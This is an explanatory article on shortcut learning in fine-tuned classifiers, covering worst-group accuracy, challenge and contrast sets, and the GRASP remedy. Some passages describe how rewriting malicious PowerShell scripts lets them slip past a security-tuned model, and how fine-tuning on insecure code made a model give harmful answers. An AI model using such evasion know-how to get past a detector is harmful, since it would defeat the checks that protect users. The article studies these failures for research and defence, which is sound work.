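# Shortcut learning in fine-tuned classifiers and the use of generated counterexamples to find and remove it

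## What is a shortcut, and how can a classifier that relies on one pass its test?

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model solves its training task with a rule its makers did not intend, one that works on the data at hand but fails elsewhere. It is easiest to see in classifiers, which are programs that give each input one label from a fixed set. For example, a spam filter sorts e-mail into wanted and unwanted, a medical model sorts X-rays into healthy and diseased, and a filter in front of a chatbot sorts messages into harmless ones and attacks.

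Developers usually build such a classifier by fine-tuning, which means taking a model already trained on a large body of text or images and training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples for one task. They first set aside a random sample of the labelled examples as a test set, and after training they count how many of these the model labels correctly. This test exposes a model that has only memorised its training examples, because it will do badly on new ones. It doesn't expose a model that relies on a rule that happens to hold throughout the dataset, because a random split leaves the same patterns in the training and test sets.

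### A 95% score from a single word

Take an invented company that wants to sort its customer messages. Its staff label 1,000 of them, 500 as urgent and 500 as not urgent. The word "immediately" is common in the urgent ones and rare in the others:

| | Contains "immediately" | Does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 475 | 25 |
| Not urgent | 25 | 475 |

Suppose the classifier learns to use only this word. It labels a message "urgent" if the word is there and "not urgent" otherwise. On a test set drawn the same way, this rule is right for 950 of every 1,000 messages, so the company sees an accuracy of 95%.

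The word is the cue, the feature of the input that the rule uses. The rule is a shortcut because it works on the training data and the test set but relies on a cue that does not define the task, so it fails when conditions change. The 50 messages where the word points to the wrong label are called conflict examples. For example, "Our payment page has been down since six this morning" is urgent but lacks the word, and "No need to answer immediately, any time next month is fine" contains the word but can wait. The rule gets all 50 wrong, which lowers its overall score by only five points.

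The rule's accuracy on other data depends on how often the word appears in each class. If the classes are equally large, the accuracy is $(p + 1 - q)/2$, where $p$ is the share of urgent messages that contain the word and $q$ is the share of non-urgent messages that do. With $p = 0.95$ and $q = 0.05$, this gives 95%. Whenever $p = q$, it gives 50%, whether the word is rare or common in both classes. For example, if the company puts up a new web form that ends every message with "please confirm immediately", then $p = q = 1$ and the classifier marks every message as urgent, even though what makes a message urgent has not changed. This is a deployment shift, a difference between the data on which developers trained and tested a model and the data it receives in use.

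The worse classifier can even score higher on the ordinary test. A rival model that ignores the word and reads the rest of the message, and is right nine times in ten whatever the word suggests, would score 90%, five points below the classifier that uses the shortcut. Their scores would be equal if conflict examples made up a tenth of the test set, and above that share the rival would lead by a growing margin.

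Worst-group accuracy reveals this. The tester sorts the examples by label and cue, which here gives the four cells of the table, then computes the accuracy in each cell and reports the lowest. The rival scores 90% and the shortcut scores 0%. But the cells that matter are small, and with 25 messages in a cell, one message changes that cell's accuracy by four points. The tester also has to suspect the word "immediately" before drawing up the table.

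### Shortcuts, overfitting and the intended rule

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many such failures under one name and compared shortcuts with other rules a model might learn. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on held-out data from the same source, which is overfitting. Shortcuts work on both and fail only on data that differ systematically from the training set, where the intended rule still works. A good held-out score, the standard evidence that a model has not overfitted, is therefore weak evidence that it has not learned a shortcut.

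"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example in which a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance once the objects could appear anywhere, because it had learned to use position. Shape would have worked equally well on the training pictures, as would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in those pictures favoured one rule over the others. People expect the network to use shape because they know what stars and moons are, so which rule is "intended" depends on human purposes and can't be determined from the dataset alone.

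The real cases in the same article follow this pattern. An image classifier recognised cows on grassland but failed to recognise them on a beach. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to tell the hospitals apart, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan. Pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others, so identifying the hospital was enough to predict pneumonia reasonably well.

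A standard example in text comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral to it. In datasets written by crowd workers, words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" are unusually common in contradictions. A classifier can therefore get many answers right by looking for a negation, without comparing the two sentences. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) measured the effect on accuracy in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model then in wide use, on about 206,000 sentence pairs, of which only 1,521 combined a negation with the label "follows". Average test accuracy was 82.5%, but worst-group accuracy, the lowest for any combination of label and presence or absence of negation, was 65.7%. They also fine-tuned an image model on Waterbirds, a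 set of bird photographs that they pasted onto backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appeared in front of water. That model reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group.

Neither model's accuracy fell to zero, unlike that of the invented one-word rule. Real classifiers tend to mix a cue with better evidence, so reliance on a shortcut is a matter of degree. In the same experiments, both models were at least 99.9% right in every group on the *training* examples, because they had fitted the exceptions too, perhaps by memorising them. The weakness appeared only on new examples from the rare groups, so developers could not have found it by checking training accuracy.

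These figures come from models that are now old, but the problem remains. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most of the existing remedies it compared lost worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the mix of species inside the rare group changed, so a good worst-group score also holds only for the groups as the tester assembled them. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes are still building tools to find classifiers that recognise one sound by another that merely accompanied it in the recordings.

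*UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, counts an attribute $A$ as spuriously correlated with a label $Y$ whenever knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label, that is, when $P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y)$. Half of the customer messages are urgent, but 95% of those containing "immediately" are, so the word qualifies. "Outage" would also qualify, although it is a good reason to call a message urgent. Someone who understands the task therefore has to remove the legitimate attributes from the formula's list of candidates. *UNMASK* also notes that a trained model may use only some of the attributes correlated with the label in the data, and finding out which ones it uses requires experiments on the model.

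### Clever Hans

Researchers had described shortcut learning under other names, including "dataset bias", "right for the wrong reasons" and the "Clever Hans effect". The last is named after a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a Berlin teacher, exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping a hoof. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans under varied conditions.

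In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst reports that the horse Hans answered correctly 98% of the time when the questioner knew which number was on the card, and 8% of the time when the questioner did not. In a further series, Hans wore large blinders. He was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners unknowingly made when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst could also make Hans answer wrongly by delaying the cue. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

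That last trial is a conflict example. Every public performance had tested the horse under the same conditions as its training, with a questioner who knew the answer and stood in plain view. Under those conditions, a horse that could add and a horse that watched heads would have given the same answers.

### Two meanings of "adversarial example"

An adversarial example is an input, chosen or made, on which a classifier errs. The literature uses the term for two rather different things.

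The older use concerns tiny computed changes to an input. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify a picture by adding a barely perceptible perturbation, computed by maximising the network's error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described such inputs as examples from the dataset with small but deliberately worst-case perturbations. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from two pictures that look identical but receive different labels.

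The other use of "adversarial example" covers natural-looking inputs that nobody has altered. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues downloaded large numbers of photographs, deleted those that a standard image classifier got right, and picked clear pictures from the rest. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs and kept 80. A different classifier, not used in the selection, scored about 2% on the finished set, whereas ordinary classifiers score 90% or more on the usual pictures of the same objects. The team put human accuracy at roughly 90%. Many of the errors looked like shortcuts, such as answering "shovel" for a picture with snow or "hummingbird" for one with a hummingbird feeder. From here on, "adversarial example" means a natural-looking input on which a learned rule gives the wrong answer.

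The distinction matters because adversarial training, the usual remedy for computed perturbations, leaves the correlation between cue and label in the training data. It adds perturbed copies of the training examples with their labels unchanged. A cow on grass with some faint noise is still a cow on grass, so the model sees no more cows on beaches than before. Weakening a shortcut requires training examples in which the label appears without its usual cue, or the cue appears with a different label.

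Adversarial training can even increase a model's reliance on a shortcut. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested twenty adversarially trained image models and found that they relied on backgrounds more than normally trained ones did. They explain this by treating training as a contest with an attacker who can change the image only by a limited amount. If the model uses only the object, the attacker can concentrate all the change there; if the model also uses the background, the attacker has to divide the change between the two. This argument holds when the limit applies to the total size of the perturbation. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, the attacker can disturb the background without having to change the object less, and the theory predicts more reliance on the background only if it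 is a stronger signal than the object.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, describe exceptions to this harm. In their analysis, training on data with per-feature perturbations reduces reliance on the cue when the correlation is moderate, and also when it is extreme if the intended feature is easy enough to learn. They checked this only on synthetic data, so it is a reason to avoid calling the harm universal, but not yet a reason to use adversarial training against shortcuts. On the natural photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 2.17% to 1.68% with an adversarially trained model. Both figures are so close to zero that they are stronger evidence that adversarial training didn't help than that it did damage.

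The two kinds of failure are also somewhat related. Geirhos and colleagues regard computed perturbations as at least partly a result of shortcut learning, since some of them alter faint patterns that predict the label in the dataset but that people cannot see. Such patterns are hard to name and even harder to write new examples against, while both are easy for the word "immediately".

### The procedure in outline

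To repair a shortcut that people can name, the developer first looks for failures, which in the company's case are messages from the new web form that the classifier has wrongly marked as urgent. Reading them together suggests that the classifier treats the word "immediately" as a sign of urgency. The developer tests this, for example by adding or deleting the word without changing how urgent the message is, and checking whether the label flips. If it does, the developer generates counterexamples, which are correctly labelled inputs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Here they are non-urgent messages with the word and urgent messages without it, in numbers that don't simply teach the opposite rule. The developer adds them to the training data, retrains the classifier, and tests it again on both ordinary messages and counterexamples that weren't used in training.

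## Why does fine-tuning on a small dataset produce shortcuts?

Small datasets contain many cues that correlate with the label by chance, and standard training does little to discourage a classifier from using them.

### Where the correlations come from

Many correlations come from how people collected the data. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) tests classifiers on several such datasets. CelebA, a collection of face photographs, contains very few blond men, so a classifier trained to recognise blond hair can do fairly well by recognising women. The training images in Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue samples, come from three hospitals. Each hospital stains slides differently, so a pattern that works for those three may fail at a fourth. For text, *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of beer reviews. Professional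 critics write more formally than casual drinkers and give lower ratings, so formal language predicts a low rating.

The habits of the people who write or label the examples can also produce shortcuts, as when crowd workers put "nobody" and "never" into their contradictions. In the invented company, an employee in a hurry might mark every message containing "immediately" as urgent without reading further. This is worse than a skewed sample because some labels in the test set are also wrong, so the classifier scores higher by repeating the employee's mistakes.

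Chance produces the rest. Suppose that 1,000 different words have nothing to do with urgency, that each occurs in 10 messages, and that the labels are coin flips. A given word falls wholly into one class with probability $2 \times 0.5^{10}$, so the expected number of such words is

$$1{,}000 \times 2 \times 0.5^{10} \approx 2.$$

More than 20 words would be split at least nine to one. With half as much data, each word would occur in only five messages, and the expected number of words that look perfect would rise from 2 to about 62.

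An ordinary test set exposes most of these chance cues. If eight of a word's ten messages go into the training set and two into the test set, about eight words will look like perfect cues in training, but for three-quarters of them at least one test message will break the pattern. Chance cues therefore mostly cause ordinary overfitting, whereas a pattern created by how the data was collected is just as strong in the test set.

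### Why training favours the cue

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which for each example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. In the company's dataset, a model that gives each label a probability of 50% has an average loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A model that uses only whether "immediately" appears, and gives 95% to the label this suggests, has an average loss of 0.20, which is 71% lower.

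Relying on the word also removes most of the pressure on the model to learn anything else. Each example changes the weights in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label. At the start, that probability is 0.5 for every message. Once the model uses the word, it falls to 0.05 for the 950 messages that follow the pattern. The model could have learned what urgency is from the broken payment pages and missed deadlines that those messages also describe, but each message now changes the weights only a tenth as much as it did at the start.

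This effect is called gradient starvation, after a 2021 paper by Pezeshki and colleagues. The gradient of the loss determines how training changes the weights. Li and colleagues observed the effect on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not toxic, in which mentions of some demographic groups correlate with toxicity. In an ordinary classifier, the gradient from examples that fit the correlation quickly fell towards zero.

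The 50 conflict examples still have large gradients, at 0.95 each. But a large model can fit 50 messages one at a time, for instance by an odd phrase or a sender's name, without learning a rule that covers them. The loss on them then falls too, leaving nothing for training to correct. In the CivilComments experiment, the gradient from the minority examples also began high and eventually decayed. Sagawa and colleagues found near-perfect training accuracy in every group, which is consistent with this account.

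All of this depends on the model learning the cue first, which often happens because gradient descent tends to pick up simple features before complicated ones, a tendency known as simplicity bias. The word "immediately" is a simple feature, whereas recognizing that "has been down since six this morning" describes an emergency requires the model to combine several words with some knowledge of what payment pages are for.

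### Predictive features and available features

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its *availability*, which is how easily the model can extract it from the input. They built artificial datasets in which they could set the two independently. Each example had an intended feature that was right 90% of the time and a cue that was right no more often. They made the cue more available by amplifying it, much as the background takes up more of a photograph than the bird does.

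When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks preferred the more available one. When that feature was amplified enough, they preferred it even when it was the worse predictor. Hermann and colleagues measured this bias against the best possible classifier for the same data. That classifier also makes some use of the more available feature, so the bias they report is only the reliance beyond what the data justified. The bias was small in linear models, appeared when they added one nonlinear layer, and grew with the depth of the network.

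They also derived a rule for the trade-off in a simplified two-layer network. If $a_i$ is the availability of feature $i$, and $\mu_i$ is a number that rises with its predictivity, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a_i \mu_i$. By this rule, a cue that is right 85% of the time outweighs a feature that is right 90% of the time once it is about 1.24 times as available. The derivation uses several approximations and gives only the direction of the bias, so 1.24 is only an illustration, not a practical threshold.

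A standard image network showed the same pattern on photographs from Waterbirds. The bird itself was almost always enough to determine the label, but the network used the background more than the background's predictive value justified. Removing patches of the background or its colour raised accuracy on birds shown against a mismatched background.

In real data, a cue's availability is harder to separate from its correlation with the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that measured availability rises with that correlation. The paper's measure can also miss a shortcut that the network learns after another one, so a low score does not rule out a suspected shortcut.

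### The statistical and geometric skews

The explanations so far apply when the intended feature is imperfect or hard to learn, but classifiers also use shortcuts when it is simple and always right. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studied that case with linear classifiers and found two separate causes.

The *statistical skew* comes from the proportions of the data. Take a label $y$ that is $+1$ or $-1$, an intended feature that always equals $y$, and a cue that equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. At the first training step every example counts equally, so the push on the cue's weight is proportional to

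$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1.$$

With $p = 0.95$, this value is 0.9, compared with 1 for the intended feature, which always predicts the label correctly. The classifier therefore starts out relying on the cue almost as much as on the intended feature.

Further training should correct this, since the best boundary for these data ignores the cue. But the gradients shrink as the loss falls, and the correction becomes extremely slow. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that after training time $t$, the cue's contribution relative to that of the intended feature is at most of the order of

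$$\frac{\ln \frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t},$$

and that it can't fall faster than in proportion to $1/\ln t$. To halve it, one has to square the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. At $p = 0.5$ the numerator is zero and the problem disappears.

The *geometric skew* would remain even if training ran forever. Gradient descent on such data tends towards the max-margin classifier, which separates the classes by a fixed margin with the smallest weights. In real image data, the team observed that the weights needed to do this grow with the number of examples, probably because a larger set contains more hard cases. Let $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ be the size of the weights needed to separate all the examples by the intended feature alone, and $\|w_{\min}\|$ the size needed for the conflict examples alone. Since there are few conflict examples, $\|w_{\min}\|$ is much smaller. Using the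 cue for the majority and memorising the few exceptions, as described above, therefore takes smaller weights than learning the intended rule for every example.

With the ratio $r = \|w_{\min}\| / \|w_{\text{all}}\|$ and a cue that takes the values $+1$ and $-1$, the weight on the cue satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{cue}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

If $r = 0.04$, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the cue then lowers an example's score by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an example that the model had classified correctly with a margin of 1. If $r$ is close to 1, the upper bound forces the weight towards zero. The theorem is less useful between these cases, because the lower bound is already zero at $r = 0.25$.

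To show that the statistical skew also affects neural networks, the team built a dataset in which every image appeared twice, once with the cue matching the label and once with the cue contradicting it. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The networks relied more on the cue after this change, even though duplicates don't alter the geometry of the data.

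For the same reason, repeating the existing conflict examples or giving them more weight evens out the proportions but does not change the geometry. New and varied conflict examples can change both, because they make the exceptions harder to fit separately. This supports generating counterexamples, although the theorems cover only linear classifiers on simple tasks.

### Would a different training objective help?

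If the loss contributes to shortcut learning, a classifier trained with a different loss might avoid it. Ordinary classifiers are discriminative, meaning they learn $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given the input. A generative classifier learns $P(x \mid y)$, the probability of the whole input given each label. It then weights each probability by how common the label is and picks the label with the highest result. It can't lower its loss much by relying on one word, because it must also model all the others.

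Li and colleagues argue that generative classifiers protect against shortcuts. On Waterbirds, their generative classifier reached 79.4% worst-group accuracy, compared with 32.2% for a standard one. On tissue images from a hospital outside the training data, it scored 90.8%, compared with 78.3%. On CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy was 61.4%, compared with 53.3%, but its overall accuracy was 79.8%, more than ten points below the standard classifier's.

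Kasa, Raavi and colleagues at Amazon (2026) dispute the claim for text in *Generative vs Discriminative?*. They first compared a small generative network with a discriminative one of nearly equal size, using artificial data in which a cue agreed with the label 90% of the time. The discriminative network had better worst-group accuracy regardless of the amount of data. They then had a language model rewrite film reviews, most of the positive ones in youth slang and most of the negative ones in mock Shakespearean English. When 90% of the training reviews followed this pattern, the worst-group accuracy of a generative classifier built on the language model GPT-2 fell almost to zero, while BERT's was about 27%. They argue that a model that has to account for the whole input also learns the cue as part of what each class looks like.

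On CivilComments the two teams got opposite results. Kasa and colleagues report worst-group accuracies between 0% and 36.7% for the generative classifier and between 38.1% and 44.8% for BERT. The smallest generative model, which scored the 0%, had probably learned nothing about toxicity, rather than learning to rely on a demographic cue. Its overall accuracy was 88.6% and its weighted F1 score (an average that combines missed cases and false alarms) was 0.833. A classifier that called every comment harmless would get the same figures if 88.6% of the comments were harmless, and another small model in the comparison has identical scores.

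How the teams chose which model to keep may explain more of the disagreement. Li's team used an accuracy measure that counts both classes equally, while the Amazon team used a score that favours the larger class. A classifier that flags more comments as toxic will have lower overall accuracy but higher accuracy on rare toxic groups, whether or not it uses a shortcut.

Even the original claim holds only under some conditions. In Li and colleagues' artificial data, a simple generative method made almost no use of the cue when the intended feature was very consistent. When that feature was noisy, the method did worse than the discriminative one on both ordinary and shifted data. They also trained all their models from scratch. The Amazon comparison is the only one here that starts from pretrained text models, and the generative classifier did worse in it, with 32.8% against 44.8% for the discriminative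 classifier. There is no good reason to expect a generative objective to protect a fine-tuned text classifier from shortcuts.

### Pretraining, model size and random seed

A pretrained model already contains many useful features, which should make the intended ones more available during fine-tuning. Results on Waterbirds give some support for this. The fine-tuned model of Sagawa and colleagues reached 60.0% worst-group accuracy, and the standard model that Li's team trained from scratch reached 32.2%, but the two teams used different settings. In the Amazon experiments on CivilComments, pretraining raised BERT's worst-group accuracy only from 42.2% to 44.8% at about the same model size, and it lowered one generative variant's from 54.0% to 40.6%.

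Zhou and colleagues give the broadest comparison of model sizes, though the models are now old. They planted cues in three sets of reviews and comments, fine-tuned BERT and three Llama models from Meta on them, and tested each model once with the planted pattern kept and once with it reversed. For example, they added the word "honestly" to none of the one-star restaurant reviews, all of the five-star ones, and intermediate shares of the rest, then reversed these shares for the second test. The table gives the fall in macro F1, a score between 0 and 1 that counts all classes equally, for some of their cues.

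| Planted cue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly", restaurant reviews | 0.310 | 0.042 | 0.562 | 0.099 |
| Formal or casual style, restaurant reviews | 0.215 | 0.030 | 0.100 | 0.251 |
| "Honestly", emotions in comments | 0.481 | 0.320 | 0.110 | 0.229 |
| Imitated author's style, emotions in comments | 0.451 | 0.313 | 0.340 | 0.367 |
| Opinion of the aroma, when rating a beer's palate | 0.211 | 0.025 | 0.089 | 0.226 |

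The average fall across all twelve combinations of dataset and cue was about 0.33 for BERT, 0.11 for Llama 2 7B, 0.16 for Llama 2 13B and 0.15 for Llama 3 8B. The much larger Llama models had smaller average falls than BERT, but the largest, Llama 2 13B, had a greater fall than Llama 2 7B. Llama 3 8B did worse than BERT on two of the subtler cues in the table. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a better model may also be better at picking up subtle patterns, which it can then use as shortcuts.

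Part of the Llama models' advantage may come from having learned the training set less well, and therefore having learned less of the cue. On restaurant reviews with "honestly", Llama 2 7B scored only 0.514 on the test that kept the pattern, while BERT scored 0.625.

The rule a model learns can also depend on the random seed, which sets such things as the order of the training examples. The largest fall in the table, 0.562, isn't marked as statistically significant in the original results, although some falls of 0.01 are. The most likely reason is that repeated runs of that model gave very different results. The Amazon team trained each of its language models with a single seed, so the 2.6-point difference it found between BERT with and without pretraining could be noise. A developer needs to fine-tune more than once to know whether a change to the data has weakened a shortcut.

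### What one security model gained and lost

These comparisons measure how much models rely on cues, but not what fine-tuning changes inside them. Fetterman (2026), in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, examined these changes by comparing Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a language model with additional training on cybersecurity text, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model with the same architecture. Both had to decide whether scripts in PowerShell, a language for administering Windows computers, were malicious.

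Fetterman mainly used 293 matched pairs of scripts. Each pair had one harmless and one malicious script of limited length, both containing the same suspicious command, so the command's presence alone could not distinguish them. Fetterman kept only pairs in which Foundation-Sec had classified both scripts correctly, then altered the activity of chosen components inside the model and recorded how its classification changed.

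Foundation-Sec inherited most of this mechanism from Llama. Much of its decision depended on four attention heads (components that gather information from earlier parts of the text) in layer 12. Intervening on them cut the average margin in favour of "malicious" from 4.71 to 0.89 and changed the verdict in 87 of the 293 pairs. Llama used the same early component and the same layer, but a different and larger set of heads. In Fetterman's interpretation, the security training added associations between the usual written form of certain commands and the verdict.

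To test those associations, Fetterman took malicious scripts that the model had recognised and rewrote them so that they did the same thing but looked different. Foundation-Sec missed 19 of 153 rewritten scripts, while Llama missed none.

An ordinary test would have favored Foundation-Sec instead. On 74 pairs in their usual form, Foundation-Sec was right every time and Llama 95.3% of the time, because Llama raised more false alarms on harmless scripts. Commands in held-out scripts also take the usual form, so relying on that form doesn't lower a model's accuracy on those scripts.

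The shortcut was more complicated than "this command means malicious". For one family of download commands, Fetterman blanked out the command's name inside the model. Llama became less confident that the scripts were malicious, as expected, but Foundation-Sec became more confident. Foundation-Sec had come to treat the name as a weak sign that a script was harmless, and it seemed to judge these scripts by the code around the name. It still missed all four scripts in which Fetterman had rewritten the name, apparently because the change also disrupted how it read the surrounding code. Instructing the model to judge scripts by their overall purpose fixed this failure but made others worse. On one set of 43 rewritten scripts, the misses rose from 5 to 12.

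The misses fell into groups of only four to six scripts, so 19 out of 153 is not an estimate of how often real attackers would succeed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is also not the parent of Foundation-Sec. Both were trained further from the same base model, so some of the difference may come from Meta's further training of Llama. Foundation-Sec's training was also much broader than fine-tuning on a small labelled set. The study is still a clear case of specialised training that improved the ordinary score and created failures that could not be detected from that score.

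### Curation as a common cause, and a proposed remedy

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) trace shortcuts to the people who assemble the dataset. A curator's choices are a common cause of the task that the examples teach and an incidental property that they share, such as a tone or a political slant. Nothing in the dataset separates the task from that property.

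Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on computer code with hidden security flaws and found that it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. This didn't happen when the training data gave an educational purpose for the same code. Only the curators' framing of the task differed between the two cases.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues try to find the incidental property without knowing it in advance. They split each example's gradient into a part that teaches the property and a part that teaches the task. They assume that the first part points in the same direction for every example, and that it is strong because the pretrained model did not already associate the property with the task. If the task is complex, the second part points in different directions for different examples, since one may teach something about databases and another something about passwords. When training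 adds up thousands of gradients, the shared direction accumulates and the task's contribution spreads over many directions. The strongest single direction in the total change to the weights should then be the shortcut.

They prove that under these assumptions the error in finding it is at most about

$$\frac{2\,\|\mu_T\|}{\bar{\alpha}_S \sqrt{r_T}},$$

plus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. Here $\|\mu_T\|$ is the size of the average task gradient, $\bar{\alpha}_S$ the average strength of the push towards the shortcut, and $r_T$ the number of directions over which the task spreads. If the shortcut's push is ten times as strong as the task's and the task spreads over 25 directions, the error is about 0.04.

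The remedy, called GRASP, fine-tunes the model twice. The first run is ordinary, and its only purpose is to find the strongest direction of change in each trained layer, given by two vectors $u$ and $v$. The second run starts again from the original model and removes that direction from every gradient $g$ before it changes the weights:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g, uv^\top \rangle\, uv^\top.$$

The model keeps what it had already learned along that direction but can't learn more along it. Keeping the earlier learning matters because a property that is incidental in the new dataset may be useful elsewhere.

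After ordinary fine-tuning on the insecure code, 4.0% of coherent responses to general questions were harmful. With GRASP, none were, and performance on the coding task fell only from 93.9% to 92.3%. On a set of bad medical advice, GRASP reduced the rate of harmful responses from 2.7% to 0.5%. The third test used real financial advice from Reddit, selected so that 70% of it leaned politically right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of right-leaning answers on other political topics from 33.6% to 47.3%, while with GRASP it rose only to 39.7%.

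All three tests used models that write text, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on classifiers. The theory assumes that every example pushes the model towards the shortcut, but conflict examples push against it. It also assumes that the task is spread over many directions. In a filter with two labels, the strongest shared direction may be the difference between the two classes, and removing it would remove what the filter is meant to learn.

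## How are failures found that the ordinary test set hides?

A random test set contains few conflict examples, so developers need another source of them to see a shortcut fail. They can write a test for a shortcut they already suspect, pay people to look for inputs that the classifier gets wrong, or have a generative model produce candidates. Testing for a suspected shortcut takes little effort and gives clear results, but it covers only what someone has thought of. Open-ended searches can find shortcuts that no one suspected, but their results are harder to interpret.

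### HANS, a test built on a suspicion

A challenge set is a test set of examples chosen so that a suspected shortcut gives wrong answers. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built one called HANS for natural language inference. They suspected that classifiers were only checking whether the words of the second sentence also appeared in the first, instead of comparing the meanings of the two sentences.

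The suspicion came from the training data, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs called MNLI. When every word of the second sentence also occurred in the first, the second sentence followed from the first in 2,158 pairs and did not in 261. Those 261 pairs conflict with the shortcut but make up less than 0.07% of the collection, so a classifier that got them all wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy on a test set with the same mix. About half of them also had a negation in the first sentence only, so a classifier could get these right by using negation as a second shortcut and still rely on word overlap.

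McCoy and colleagues tested three versions of the rule, each a special case of the one before. For each version, the table gives a pair on which it is right, a pair on which it is wrong, and BERT's accuracy on both kinds of pair after fine-tuning on MNLI.

| The second sentence follows if... | Rule is right | Rule is wrong | BERT, rule right | BERT, rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all its words occur in the first | The banker near the judge saw the actor. → The banker saw the actor. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. | 95% | 16% |
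| it is an unbroken run of words from the first | The artist and the student called the judge. → The student called the judge. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. | 99% | 4% |
| it is a complete grammatical unit of the first | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. | 98% | 16% |

On MNLI's own test set, the same model scored 84%.

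For each version of the rule, the team wrote ten sentence templates, five on which the rule works and five on which it fails, and filled each template with words to make 1,000 pairs. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so that a classifier could not get a pair right by ruling out implausible sentences, such as one in which a book reads a student. For templates that depend on how a particular verb behaves, they used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the training data in the relevant constructions, because otherwise a low score might only mean that the classifier had seen too few examples of the verb.

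Including both pairs where the second sentence follows from the first and pairs where it doesn't made it possible to distinguish BERT's errors from guessing. A classifier that guessed at random would score about 50% on each kind. BERT answered "follows" almost every time, but its average of between 52% and 57% would have looked like guessing on its own. The results for single templates show that BERT had learned some exceptions. It was right about half the time when the second sentence came from a clause after "if" or a similar word, but never when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first.

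HANS is also harder for people than MNLI. Crowd workers scored 76% on it and three linguists scored 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well when the second sentence followed from the first (75%) and when it didn't (77%), so difficulty alone doesn't explain why BERT's errors are concentrated in one of these two groups.

A challenge set, like worst-group accuracy, reveals a shortcut only if somebody has already guessed what it is. The invented company's staff could write a hundred messages in an afternoon to test whether the classifier relies on "immediately", but they couldn't do the same for a cue that nobody had noticed.

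### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed a test that requires less foresight. Experts take examples from the ordinary test set and edit each one just enough to change its correct label. For instance, they turned a negative film review into a positive one by editing a few phrases, such as changing "copious" gags to "hilarious" ones. This is a counterfactual edit, a minimal change to an existing input that alters one feature, with or without changing the correct label. The edit preserves the rest of the input, including cues that nobody has identified. A classifier that relies on the reviewer's style will therefore give both versions the same label and get one wrong.

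The team made contrast sets for ten datasets. BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8% on the original test set to 84.2% on the contrast set. A model that judged whether an argument supports or opposes a claim fell from 90.3% to 85.7%, and one that answered yes/no questions fell from 86.1% to 71.1%. A stricter measure, consistency, counts a success only if the model gets the original and all its edited versions right. BERT's consistency on the film reviews was 77.8%. If BERT was also 93.8% accurate on the reviews that the experts edited, before they edited them, it failed on the edited version of about one in six reviews that it had labelled correctly.

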